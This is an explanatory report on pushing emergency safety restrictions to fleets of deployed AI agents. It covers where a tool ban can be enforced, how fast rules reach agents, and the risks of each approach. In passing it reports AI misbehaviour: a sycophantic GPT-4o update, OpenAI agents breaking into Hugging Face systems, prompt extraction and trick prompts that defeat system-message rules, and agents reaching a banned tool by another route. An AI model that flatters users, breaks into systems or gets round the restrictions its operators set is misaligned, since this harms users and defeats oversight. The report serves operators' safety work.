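# Propagating live safety policy updates across fleets of deployed AI agents

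## What has to happen between deciding on a rule and an agent obeying it

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses a step, the software carries it out with a tool and returns the result, and the model chooses again until it finishes the task or needs a person. Businesses use agents to answer customers, write code and operate other software, and a large business may run thousands of copies at once. When the people responsible decide that agents must stop doing something previously allowed, propagating that policy update means turning the decision into a rule and putting it into force in every running copy. This takes time because the decision, the text of the rule and the processes that must obey it are in different places, often controlled by different people.

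### The parts of an agent and who controls them

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, divides an agent into a model, a harness (the instructions and guardrails the model works under), tools, and an environment, meaning the place where the agent runs and the files and systems within its reach. For following a rule on its way to an agent, a slightly different division is handier:

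- The model proposes the next step.
- The instructions are text that the model reads before and during its work.
- The surrounding software runs the loop and passes the model's proposals on to the tools, or refuses to.
- The tools are the services the agent calls, such as a mailbox or a customer database.
- The credentials are the keys and tokens by which those services recognise the agent and limit what it can touch.

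A rule can attach to any of these parts, and the choice affects both its speed and its strength.

One party rarely controls all five. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an article on the European Union's AI Act, distinguishes the providers of general-purpose models, the providers who build systems on those models, and the deployers who use the systems. The model company can change the model for everyone who uses it. But as the article points out, it cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when the model is combined with particular tools. It may also never hear of a fault in a tool that one business built for itself. That business usually writes the instructions, connects the tools and issues the credentials. In Claude's own apps, users also choose which tools to enable, and can set each action to run freely, wait for approval or stay blocked. Where these choices conflict, the software needs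 an order of precedence. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an organisation's managed settings override the developer's own, according to Anthropic's documentation, except in a few cases where a stricter value from the developer still applies.

A session is one continuous run of an agent, from start to exit. It may last seconds, or weeks if a developer leaves it open. A fleet is all the running copies that one operator or vendor is responsible for, so a travel agency and the company that supplies its model would have very different fleets. Agents can also hand parts of a task to subagents, which are additional copies working in parallel. An operator who counts only the sessions staff opened will miss them.

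An agent's policy is the set of rules on what it may do. An operator can keep the current policy on a policy server, a central service that supplies it to the agents. A rule takes effect at an enforcement point, where software checks a proposed action against the policy and allows or refuses it. Saving a new rule on the policy server therefore does not protect anyone until the enforcement points apply it.

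### A leaking tool

Suppose a travel company runs 4,000 sessions of a customer-service agent, some on its servers and some on the laptops of its call-centre staff. One of the agent's tools looks up bookings. After a faulty software change, the tool sometimes returns another traveller's passport details along with the itinerary, and the agent copies those details into chats and e-mails. An employee reports this at 10:00. The company cannot take the booking system offline, because its airport desks depend on it. It has to stop all 4,000 sessions from calling the lookup tool while they continue their other work.

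The company and its timetable are invented, but similar faults have occurred. On May 1, 2025, the project management software company Asana released a server that gave AI models access to its customers' data. A bug in the server may have let users see other organisations' data, which could have included project details, discussions and uploaded files, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. The security firm UpGuard reported that Asana identified the bug on June 4, took the server offline and fixed the code, and that there was no sign attackers had exploited it. In a later case, agents published material themselves. Glow's *PixelLeak* (September 2026), a security vendor's account of its own findings, describes more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations that became public on the code-sharing site GitHub after developers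 asked coding agents to attach screenshots to their work.

Asana's bug went unnoticed for 34 days. Delivering a rule faster does not shorten that period, and an hour saved in delivery matters little by comparison. The calculation that follows excludes the period and starts when somebody reports the fault.

### The sum of delays

For any one agent, the time from the report to safety is:

**total delay = deciding + writing and checking + waiting for rollout stages + delivery + loading + finishing or stopping actions already started**

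The sum is exact if each step waits for the one before it. It overstates the total if steps overlap, for instance when an engineer drafts the rule while a manager is still deciding. The table follows one of the travel company's agents, which was in the middle of a long export of bookings when the rule arrived.

| Term | Time in the example | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding | 40 minutes | People |
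| Writing and checking the rule | 20 minutes | People, helped by preparation |
| Waiting for rollout stages | 30 minutes | How much testing the operator wants |
| Delivery | 30 minutes | Engineering |
| Loading | Under a second | Engineering, and sometimes the user |
| Actions already started | 15 minutes | Engineering, up to the point of no return |
| **Total** | **2 hours 15 minutes** | |

Deciding on a rule includes confirming that the report is true, finding the tool responsible and reaching someone with the authority to interrupt the business. Monitoring software can raise an alarm sooner, but a person usually has to judge whether the alarm justifies stopping work. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later conceded that early signs of misbehaviour "could have triggered an earlier response", as quoted in ITPro's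 *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

Writing the rule can take almost no time if the operator has already prepared a kill switch, a control that turns off a feature or a set of agents without new software. Checking the rule is harder to speed up, because somebody has to confirm that it names the right tool, covers every route to that tool, and blocks nothing else.

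The next term comes from staged rollout, the practice of releasing a change to a small share of the fleet and widening it if nothing breaks. The travel company tries its rule on 40 agents for half an hour. *MobileConfig* (Guo, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) describes a longer process for Meta's phone apps. After a reviewer accepts a change to an app's settings, the system tests it on 0.5% of users for 30 minutes and then on half of all users for four hours, or 4.5 hours in all. Software can run these tests and check the results automatically, but each stage has to last long enough for a mistake to show, so an operator who shortens a stage accepts more risk.

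Engineers have made the most progress on delivery. A server can push a new policy to agents as soon as it changes, or each agent can pull the policy, usually at a fixed interval. At Meta, a change to server settings can take effect across more than a million machines in seconds, according to @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*. Those machines are permanently connected and belong to one company. Claude Code runs largely on developers' own computers and uses pull. According to Anthropic's documentation, it fetches the policy at startup and every hour while a session is active. The travel company's agents also pull once an hour, which is why the table shows a half-hour.

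A machine can receive a new rule before it starts applying it. Meta's phone apps normally keep using any value they have already read until the app restarts, so that a button does not change colour while someone is using it. Claude Code applies most changes to running sessions, though a few take effect only at the next launch. In an interactive session, some others, such as a change to a hook (a command that runs automatically at set moments), wait until the developer accepts a dialog, so a developer can delay a rule after managers have done their part. A plain ban on a tool does not need the developer's consent.

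The remaining problem is work the agent began before the rule loaded. Every action has a commit point, the last moment at which the system can withhold it before its effect becomes lasting. The system can hold an e-mail containing a stranger's passport number while it is in the outbox, but applying a new policy after it is sent is too late. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories about flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In five of them, an approval remained usable after something it depended on had changed, such as a rewritten script or a tightened policy. Cancelling the agent's current request is not enough either. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Serving a Revisable World*, note that the cancelled run may leave buffered output and outstanding work, which must also stop affecting the application.

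Instant delivery and a way to abort the export would save the travel company 45 of the 135 minutes in the table. The other 90 go to deciding on the rule, writing it, checking it and running the trial.

### The first agent, half the fleet and the last agent

Deciding and writing take the same time for the whole fleet, but the later terms vary between agents, so a single figure for the delay would not show how widely it varies. The 40 agents in the travel company's trial receive the rule at 11:00, one hour after the report. General release follows at 11:30. Because the remaining agents make their hourly requests at different times, half the fleet has the rule by about 12:00 and every connected agent has it by 12:30. The last agent is on a laptop whose owner closes the lid at 11:20 and opens it at 9:00 on Wednesday. That agent works under the old policy for another twenty minutes before its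 next request, so it comes under the rule 23 hours and 20 minutes after the report.

Each of these times matters for a different reason. The first shows that the rule works, but an announcement at 11:00 that the restriction was live would have been true of only one agent in a hundred. If harm builds up steadily with every agent that keeps calling the tool, the time when most of the fleet has the rule matters most. Between the report and full coverage, the company's agents spend roughly 8,000 agent-hours able to call the leaking tool. About half of those hours fall before the first agent has the rule, and the laptop adds twenty minutes to the total. But if a single further leak would be a disaster, the company should worry about the laptop.

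Guo and colleagues measured such a spread in production. They changed one setting and measured the share of the apps' reads that returned the new value. Under ordinary pull, the share was 26% after four hours and 85% after a day. Notifying phones at once, without restarting the app, raised it to 40% after four hours and 92% after a day. They infer that a forced restart would bring it close to 100% almost immediately, but they did not try this on the public because it would have disrupted too many users. The gap between a device being told of a change and its software acting on it also applies to agents that run all day on servers, but the percentages do not, because phone apps lie idle for long periods.

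Staleness is how long an agent keeps using a policy after its replacement exists. In an experiment reported in *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), agents that relied on a stored copy of the policy took an action that the current policy forbade in 120 of 240 trials. When they reread the policy before acting, this happened in 1 of 240 trials.

Version skew occurs when parts of a fleet run different versions of the software, the model or the policy. In an emergency, old software may be unable to process a new kind of rule. Some versions stay in use for years. For example, 1% of the installations of Meta's largest Android app were more than 987 days old.

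### Why a restriction differs from an ordinary update

A restriction is a policy change that only removes permissions. Delaying a new feature by a day makes customers wait a day for it, but each extra hour spent testing a restriction meant to stop a leak lets every agent outside the test leak for another hour. The operator has to weigh those leaks against the chance that the rule is wrong, multiplied by the work it would stop. If the travel company's engineer had blocked every tool whose name begins with "booking", the agents would also have lost the ability to cancel trips and issue refunds, and releasing the rule to all 4,000 at once would have halted customer service.

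Withdrawing a mistaken restriction can take as long as delivering it. In 2016 a Meta developer accidentally changed the maximum number of comments an app would fetch from 25 to 0, and users saw no comments. Engineers quickly corrected the value on the server. Meta had no emergency push for its apps at the time, so it had to wait more than a day for most phones to restart the app and apply the correction.

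An operator can apply a restriction at once and explain it afterwards, but hold back a new permission until somebody has approved it. That suits the leaking tool, since the company can restore a blocked lookup in the afternoon but cannot undo the leak of a passport number. The case for immediate restriction is weaker where stopping an agent also does damage. An agent that has cancelled a customer's old flight and then loses permission to book the new one leaves the customer with no flight.

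## Choosing where to enforce the restriction

The travel company can enforce its ban on the booking lookup in any of six places: the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), the system prompt, a separate safety classifier, the permission rules in the agent's software, a gateway that all tool calls pass through, or the dispatch system that assigns work. A ban in the weights or the prompt works only if the model follows it. Permission rules, gateways and dispatch systems are ordinary code, so they apply regardless of what the model proposes. With a classifier, a model makes the judgement and code acts on it.

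### The model's weights and its system prompt

Changing a model by training requires its maker to collect examples of the desired behaviour, train on them, test for side effects and deploy the new version. The travel company cannot do this to a model it rents, and the maker would have little reason to change the model for every customer because one customer's tool leaks. Going back to an earlier version is quicker, but it helps only when the newer version introduced the fault, and here an older model would also call the leaking lookup.

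A system prompt is the standing text that a model reads before each conversation, and changing it takes only an edit. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT service, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update began to go out on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. Staff monitored it for two days and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed the system prompt late on Sunday night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

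The prompt change therefore went in at least a day before the rollback finished. OpenAI credits it with reducing "much of the negative impact", but did not publish a measurement of the effect or say how long the new prompt took to reach every conversation. The 24-hour rollback is close to a best case for changing weights, because OpenAI already had the earlier version, had run it in public and needed no new training. It spread the switch over a day to keep the service stable, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

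For the travel company, the edit would be one sentence telling agents not to call the lookup tool. It would reach every conversation that starts after the new text arrives. A session already under way may keep the old text unless the software inserts the new version, and subagents may have their own prompts.

The model may also disobey. In one OpenAI test, the system message barred the model from saying "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and a user's message tried to trick it into saying the phrase. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives a pass rate of 78% for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and 64% for the smaller gpt-oss-20b. A stronger model serving ordinary travellers should do much better than these two against deliberate tricks. But if each of the 4,000 agents handled ten booking questions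 an hour, and the model ignored the ban once in a thousand questions, the fleet would still make 40 forbidden lookups an hour.

Users can sometimes extract a prompt, too. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the updated GPT-4o into revealing its hidden instructions, which he then compared with those in use after the rollback. If an emergency rule in the prompt names a leaking tool, anyone who extracts the prompt would learn which tool leaks.

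### Classifiers that read a written policy

A safety classifier is a separate model that sorts text into allowed and forbidden. It can check an agent's proposed tool calls or draft replies, and software then blocks whatever it flags. For the travel company, this would be narrower than banning the tool, because agents could still look up bookings and only replies containing someone else's passport details would be blocked. The classifier would need information identifying the customer, because a customer's own passport number looks much the same as a stranger's.

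Companies have traditionally built classifiers by training a model on thousands of labelled examples. The policy itself is not an input to such a classifier, so a policy change requires new labels and retraining. An hour into an incident, the travel company might have only three examples, which is too few to retrain on.

In October 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models that can apply a new policy without retraining. They take a written policy and the content to judge, and return a verdict with the reasoning behind it (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). An operator changes the policy by editing the text. OpenAI based the models on the approach of an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, whose policies its staff can update in production faster than they could retrain a classifier, though OpenAI doesn't say how much faster. OpenAI often launches new models with strict policies and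 adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

OpenAI tested the models by giving them several policies at once. It counted an answer as correct only if the model applied every one of them correctly. On this measure, OpenAI reports the following scores:

| Model | Accuracy across all policies at once |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
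| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, without the extra training | 32.1% |

The models would apply a single rule more accurately than these figures suggest. OpenAI did not say how many policies it combined, but if there were five, and errors on them were independent, 46.3% overall would mean about 86% on each (the fifth root of 0.463). That error rate, about one in seven, would still be far too high for passport numbers. On OpenAI's public moderation test from 2022, both gpt-oss-safeguard models scored 82.9% on F1, which penalises both missed violations and false alarms. On ToxicChat, a public set of chatbot queries, they scored between 79% and 80%, slightly below GPT-5 Thinking.

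According to OpenAI, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a model that reasons from the policy, so the model may be less accurate on complex risks. Reasoning is also slow and uses a lot of computing, up to 16% of the total in some of OpenAI's launches. To save time, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner will examine, and sometimes runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously so that users don't have to wait. An asynchronous check can end a harmful conversation early, but it would not help a traveller whose passport number had been sent out while the check was running. The travel company would therefore have to hold each reply until the check had finished.

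Any classifier that follows a policy also repeats the policy's mistakes. In *PolicyBank*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied customer-service agents whose written rules differed from what the business wanted. One airline rule offered compensation to eligible customers who complained about a delay and wanted to change or cancel their flight. The airline meant to compensate all eligible customers who complained about a delay, but agents that followed the text turned away those who didn't want to change or cancel. Choi and colleagues point out that systems that translate written policies into code have the same problem, because they apply flawed rules faithfully. Their method lets an agent revise its reading of a policy after a tester corrects it, and closed up to 82% of the gap to a human oracle. It learns from test runs and feedback, which an operator has little time to collect in an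 emergency.

The travel company's safest course is to ban the booking lookup tool by name, which leaves agents little to interpret. An instruction such as "Do not look up bookings to answer questions about itineraries" would still let an agent look one up to check a baggage allowance, and the tool could return a stranger's passport details.

### Permission rules and gateways

The software around the model can keep a list of blocked tools. If the model tries to call a booking lookup tool that is on the list, the software returns a refusal instead of a result. An administrator blocks a tool by adding one entry to the list. Claude Code works this way.

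Such a list applies only to agents that run that software and have loaded the current version. If the company uses agents from three vendors, it has to write the ban three times, probably in three formats. On a laptop, a determined user may be able to alter the software. A rule that bans a tool by name also may not block every route to the same data. For example, an agent with a web browser could open the booking site and read the itinerary there.

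A gateway is a service between agents and their tools that checks every call against the policy, then forwards or refuses it. The check therefore runs outside the agent's machine. *Manage Access Policies* (2026), from the data-infrastructure company Redpanda, documents one example, a preview feature. Each rule permits or forbids an action by certain users, groups or agents on a certain resource. The software evaluates the rules on every request and denies any request that no rule permits. A matching "forbid" rule overrides all permissions.

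That order of precedence is useful in an emergency. The travel company may have granted access to the lookup tool through dozens of roles and exceptions. One "forbid" rule on calls to the tool lets the company override them all without finding them first, and deleting the rule later restores them. The rule should name only the lookup tool rather than the whole booking server, so that cancellations and refunds continue.

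Redpanda checks each rule when an administrator saves it, and rejects misspelt actions and many conditions that could never apply. It still accepts some rules that never match anything, such as one with a condition that a setting equals "false". Changes also reach the enforcement points asynchronously, so an administrator should attempt a forbidden call after saving and confirm that it fails.

A gateway helps most with the agents that are slowest to update. The sleeping laptop took 23 hours and 20 minutes to come under the rule because its agent had to fetch the policy, but a gateway can enforce the rule without any update on the laptop. If the company released the rule to the whole fleet at 11:30 and the gateway had it a minute later, every agent outside the trial would lose access at 11:31, 91 minutes after the report. The laptop's first lookup on waking would fail. An export that makes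 a separate call for each booking would also stop at its next call, although a single long call that the gateway had already forwarded would continue.

### Withholding the work: Waymo's freeway restrictions

A dispatch system decides which jobs go to which agents. The travel company could set its dispatch system to send every booking question to human staff. The change would affect new jobs within seconds, but it would not restrain agents that are already in a conversation or that decide to look up a booking while handling a refund request. It also would not affect sessions that call-centre staff open and direct themselves. It is the least selective of the six choices, since customers with harmless booking questions would have to wait for a person.

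Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has repeatedly used restrictions of this sort. Its filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, give the dates of both the restrictions and the software repairs. Waymo operates the whole fleet and can change either the cars' software or the trips they accept, although the cars are not language-model agents.

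On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road and kept driving at reduced speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded the same day by using weather-related controls and map changes to keep all 3,791 affected vehicles away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. When Waymo filed the report on May 6, it was still developing the permanent repair.

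Freeway construction zones proved harder. On May 18, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and updated the software between June 16 and June 29. It began resuming freeway operations on June 25. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) dates the gradual return of freeway rides to late July.

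Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that the incidents continued, with eight cases of cars in closed freeway lanes recorded by Waymo between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets the same day but continued freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. Waymo had offered freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026), and it continued to provide more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets.

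Waymo took 18 days to validate and install an earlier fix, even though it hurried. In autumn 2025, some of its cars stopped for school buses and then set off again too soon. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) shows that engineers had already developed the fix by October 30, when a Waymo committee decided to deploy it outside the normal release schedule. Waymo then validated it and installed it in stages on 3,067 vehicles from November 5 to November 17.

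| Fault | Restriction on driving | Software repair |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, 2025 | None recorded in the filing | 18 days from the decision to the last car |
| Flooded roads, April 2026 | Same day as the incident | In development 16 days after the restriction |
| Freeway construction, May 2026 | Day after the incidents | Complete 41 days after the restriction |
| Closed freeway lanes, autumn 2026 | Two days after the latest incidents | In development 19 days after the restriction |

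The restrictions were faster because they did not depend on the ability that had failed. Keeping a car off freeways protects it from closed freeway lanes even if it cannot reliably recognise them, whereas a software repair has to make it recognise them. Similarly, the travel company can block the lookup without knowing why it returns the wrong passport.

Repairs can also be inadequate even after they reach every vehicle. California's regulator said Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones despite corrections the company made after May. NHTSA is investigating whether the school-bus update worked, and most of the school-bus violations came after Waymo said it had deployed that update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). An operator that lifts a restriction as soon as a repair is installed relies on tests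 that may have missed something.

Waymo's record is an incomplete guide to how quickly a restriction can take effect in an emergency. The filings give timing in days rather than hours, and they don't cover what happened to cars that were on a freeway when the restriction began. The autumn dates also reflect the time Waymo took to decide. Eleven incidents occurred before Waymo imposed a pause that it could apply within a day.

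### The six places compared

The table separates published times from estimates for the travel company. The estimates exclude the time needed to approve and write the rule and to run any trial on a few agents first. They are rough, and an operator should replace them with its own measurements.

| Place | Documented time | Estimate for the travel company | Agents reached | What enforces the rule |
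|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | About 24 hours to restore an earlier GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Weeks for new training, if the maker agreed to it | Every user of that model version | The model's learned behaviour |
| System prompt | Changed on the night of the day OpenAI recognised the fault; no time given for full effect (OpenAI) | Minutes for new conversations on servers | Sessions that load the new text | The model following text |
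| Policy-reading classifier | Less time than retraining a classifier; no figure given (OpenAI) | An hour or more, mostly for testing | Agents whose messages or calls pass through it | A model's judgement, then code |
| Permission rules | Hourly check in Claude Code | Half an hour on average, an hour at most while connected | Agents running that software with the new rules | Code on the agent's machine |
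| Tool gateway | Takes effect some time after saving; no figure given (Redpanda) | Seconds to a minute | Every agent whose calls pass through it, including laptops that were asleep | Code on a central service |
| Dispatch system | Same day for flooded roads (NHTSA), next day for freeways (NHTSA) | Seconds for new jobs | Agents that receive work from it | Code, until the agent has the job |

The documented times are hard to compare because OpenAI's 24 hours covers a deliberate, gradual switch of models, while Waymo's dates include committee meetings. A bigger problem is that some systems have no documented times. An operator can't promise an update time when it knows only that a gateway applies rules "asynchronously" or that a classifier needs "less time" to update, so it has to time its own system before an emergency.

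### The case against relying on a gateway

On these estimates a gateway looks like the best place for the travel company's ban, but it concentrates risk. If it breaks down, none of the 4,000 agents can use any tool behind it. An attacker who takes control of it may gain access to all of those tools. A careless rule can also affect the whole fleet. Redpanda gives the example of a "forbid" rule that reads a label without first checking that the label exists. Such a rule causes an error on every unlabelled agent, and the system treats that error as a refusal, so the rule would block access to all of them. Redpanda's software does not save rules with this mistake, but it cannot detect that an administrator has named the wrong tool.

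Running a second copy of the gateway helps with breakdowns. If one gateway is out of service 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year, two copies that failed independently would both be down for only about half a minute a year. Duplication doesn't contain a bad rule, however, because the rule would reach both copies. Each additional copy must also receive emergency restrictions, which brings back a small part of the delivery problem that the gateway was meant to remove.

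A more serious objection is that some actions never pass through the gateway. Redpanda's rules cover a fixed list of resources, including agents, model providers and tools, and cannot govern Redpanda's own data pipelines or knowledge bases. The travel company's agents might reach the booking system through a browser, or through a script containing an old password. The company can close those routes by giving the booking credentials only to the gateway, so the booking system rejects agents' direct calls. This makes the gateway a more valuable target for attackers, and the company has to prepare it before an incident because there isn't time in the first hour.

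A gateway also cannot withhold information that an agent already has. If an agent looked up a booking at 9:55, the stranger's passport number may still be in the conversation when the ban takes effect. The agent can copy the number into a chat reply without another lookup. E-mailing the number would normally require a tool call, but a rule against the lookup tool would not stop that call.

The value of a gateway therefore depends on how many of the dangerous actions pass through it. For customer-service agents with a dozen business tools, that may be nearly all of them. A coding agent on a developer's computer can delete files or send them elsewhere with an ordinary command that bypasses the gateway, so the permission rules in the agent's own software matter more for a fleet of these agents.

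The travel company should put the ban in the gateway first, then add it to the agents' own permission rules, which would still apply if the company had to bypass a broken gateway. It should also edit the prompt to tell agents that lookups are unavailable and that staff will take booking questions, so that the agents do not waste time retrying or looking for a workaround. A classifier could check outgoing messages in conversations that already contain lookup results, but it would take longer to test than the other measures. Until it is ready, the company can end those conversations and have staff contact the customers.

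## Delivering the new rule by push, by pull or by both

A rule that the agents' own software enforces has to reach every machine that runs agents, by push, by pull or by both. Companies that manage office computers and phones face the same choice, and their products' documentation gives many delivery times. It also calls the small program that fetches and applies settings on each machine an "agent". That program contains no language model, so "client" is a less confusing name for it.

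### Four ways to carry a rule

Fixed-interval polling is the simplest form of pull. At a set interval, the agent sends the policy server a request, usually with the version number of its current policy. The server returns the new policy if there is one, or a short reply that nothing has changed. A rule published just after a request doesn't reach the agent until the next request.

The agent has to start the exchange because of HTTP, the protocol on which the web runs. Loreto, Saint-Andre and colleagues (2011), in *Known Issues and Best Practices for the Use of Long Polling*, explain that a standard HTTP server can answer a request but cannot contact a client unprompted. Long polling works around this by delaying the answer:

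1. The agent sends a request and waits.
2. The server holds the request open until the policy changes or a time limit passes.
3. If the policy changes, the server sends it at once as the answer. If the limit passes first, the server sends an empty answer.
4. The agent sends another request, usually straight away.

The server therefore nearly always has a request it can answer. Loreto and colleagues put the average delay close to one network transit, the time a message takes to travel one way. The maximum is more than three transits, because a second change may come just after the server has answered the first. If the time limit is too long, proxies (servers that relay traffic between the agent and the policy server) may drop the request. Experiments have succeeded with limits of up to 120 seconds, but Loreto and colleagues consider 30 seconds safer.

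A streaming connection removes most of the repeated requests. The agent sends one request, and the server sends each change as another piece of a single, unending response. On a perfect network, each change would reach the agent after one trip from the server. But HTTP allows a proxy to collect a whole response before forwarding any of it, and an agent behind such a proxy would receive nothing even though its connection was open. Long polling works with most proxies because each response is complete, so it is the safer choice for laptops that join unfamiliar networks.

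The agent also needs to report whether it applied the rule. Envoy, an open-source program that routes traffic between a company's services, does this by acknowledging each configuration pushed to it. According to Envoy's *xDS REST and gRPC protocol*, the server sends a configuration with a version number and a nonce, a label that identifies that one message. Envoy tries to apply the configuration, then replies with the nonce and the last version it applied successfully. The reply contains the new version number if the update worked. If Envoy rejected the update, the reply contains the earlier number, and the last valid configuration stays in force. Checking the rule before sending it cannot replace this step because, according to Envoy's documentation, the server and client may have different versions of the format's definitions and so apply different checks.

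An AI agent's software should acknowledge a ban only after the part that checks tool calls has loaded it. JumpCloud's *Understand Windows Policy Timing* describes a device-management product whose client picks up a policy change within 60 seconds, but the change takes effect only when Windows next refreshes its settings, which happens every 60 to 120 minutes. If a client like this acknowledged a rule on receipt, the operator could believe for up to two hours that the rule was in force when it was not.

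### What polling costs in time and traffic

Let P be the polling interval, and suppose the agents' polls are spread evenly across it. After a time t, the agents whose poll fell within that time have the rule:

**share updated = t/P, up to t = P**

If agents poll at an interval of P, the mean delay is P/2 and the longest is P. With hourly polling, a quarter of the travel company's 4,000 agents would have the rule after 15 minutes and all of them after an hour, with a mean delay of 30 minutes.

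If each of N agents polls the server once every P units of time, the server receives N/P requests per unit of time. For 100,000 agents, hourly polling produces about 28 requests a second, and polling every minute produces about 1,667. The mean delay before an agent receives an update is P/2, so halving the delay doubles the load.

Fleet size determines whether the polling load matters. With one-minute polling, the travel company would handle 67 small requests a second, which is a light load for a web server. After the general release at 11:30, every connected agent would be under the rule by 11:31 instead of 12:30. An operator of that size has little reason to poll only hourly. At the same one-minute interval, a vendor with 100,000 sessions would handle 144 million requests a day, nearly all of them when nothing had changed.

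Long polling with a 60-second limit generates the same 1,667 requests a second while the policy is unchanged, because each agent renews its request every minute. It also keeps 100,000 requests open, but it cuts the mean delay from 30 seconds to a fraction of a second. Loreto and colleagues note that open connections usually use few resources, but that open HTTP requests can use significant resources and that some servers and proxies limit their number.

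Some polls fail. If each poll fails independently with probability f, the share of agents still using the old policy after k polls is f^k. If f is 5%, about 200 of the 4,000 agents would still lack the rule after their first poll, about ten after their second, and probably none or one after their third. The mean delay would rise to P/2 + Pf/(1 − f), or about 33 minutes for hourly polling.

This result is too favourable because it assumes that each poll fails independently. A laptop behind a firewall that blocks the policy server fails every time. If 1% of the fleet were blocked this way, 40 agents would keep the old rule however often they polled. Polling more often helps an agent recover sooner from a brief fault, but someone has to find and repair a permanent one.

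### Push for speed, with pull behind it

Many systems use both push and pull. The server pushes a notification to connected agents. Each agent also pulls when it starts, when it reconnects, and on a slower regular schedule. The server compares the policy version each agent reports with the version that agent should have.

Firefox works largely this way. According to Mozilla's *Remote Settings*, the service that sends the browser new settings and blocklists uses push notifications and a 24-hour timer. A Mozilla developer says in a bug report that the browser also synchronises shortly after it starts.

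The notification can prompt the device to download the rule instead of containing the rule itself. Patch My PC, which sells software for use with Microsoft's device-management service Intune, inspected one of Intune's notifications to Windows and found an identification number, a version number for the message format and a placeholder, but no settings. The notification wakes the device, which then contacts Intune and downloads the policy. Repeated or out-of-order notifications do no harm because the device always fetches the current policy.

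Pulling on reconnection would help with the travel company's sleeping laptop. Under hourly polling, its agent used the old policy for 20 minutes after the owner opened the lid. That would not happen if the software fetched the policy on waking and let the agent act only after the fetch finished. The software should open the push connection before it fetches the policy, because in the opposite order the agent could miss a rule published between the two steps.

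For the background comparison, the server needs a list of every agent that should have the rule. OpenTelemetry's *Open Agent Management Protocol* defines a common way for data-collection clients from different vendors to receive configurations and report their status. In the protocol's Go implementation, documented on pkg.go.dev, the client marks each configuration as applied or failed and must save the result so that it survives restarts.

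A version number can still be misleading if a local file overrides part of the policy. Clients that use the protocol can therefore send their effective configuration, meaning all the settings in use, even if these come from several files. Splunk's *Effective configuration of OTel Collectors* shows how an administrator can view it. Apple devices can likewise report changes in their state without waiting for a server request.

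Adding push to pull shortens the average delay much more than the longest delay. Suppose a push reaches 95% of the travel company's connected agents within seconds, and the other 200 wait for their hourly poll. The mean delay across the fleet falls from 30 minutes to about 90 seconds, but the last agent may still wait an hour. Those 200 agents could still call the leaking tool for a total of about 100 agent-hours, compared with 2,000 for the whole fleet under hourly polling alone. If the agents polled every five minutes instead, the total would fall to about eight agent-hours and the longest wait to five minutes, but the fleet would send 13 requests a second.

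### When the whole fleet asks at once

The formula t/P fails if polls bunch together. Suppose the call-centre staff all start their agents at 9:00, and each agent polls hourly from then on. A ban published at 9:05 would reach none of those agents until 10:00, 55 minutes later. The server would also be idle for most of the hour and then receive all the requests at once.

The Amazon Builders' Library article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes similar bunching at Amazon, where requests that machines sent once a minute clustered in the first few seconds of each minute. Jitter fixes this by shifting each machine's requests by a different amount. For scheduled work, Amazon gives each machine an offset that looks random but stays the same every time. Any overload then follows a regular pattern, which makes its cause easier to find.

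A larger surge follows an interruption. If the policy server restarts and 100,000 agents all reconnect within a second, the load is 60 times that of polling once a minute. Agents that fail to connect then retry, adding to the load. Retries can also multiply when one service depends on another. In Amazon's example, a request passes through five layers of services and each layer tries three times, so an overloaded database at the bottom receives 243 times its normal load.

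Agents should therefore wait longer after each failure, up to a maximum, and add a random amount to each wait. Spreading 100,000 reconnections over five minutes reduces the rate to 333 a second. It also delays any rule published during the interruption by an average of two and a half minutes.

A push that notifies every agent to fetch the policy can cause a surge in traffic. If the file is 50 kilobytes, 100,000 agents download five gigabytes. That would take 40 gigabits a second if sent in one second, or about 1.3 gigabits a second if spread over 30 seconds. A short emergency rule could instead be included in the notification.

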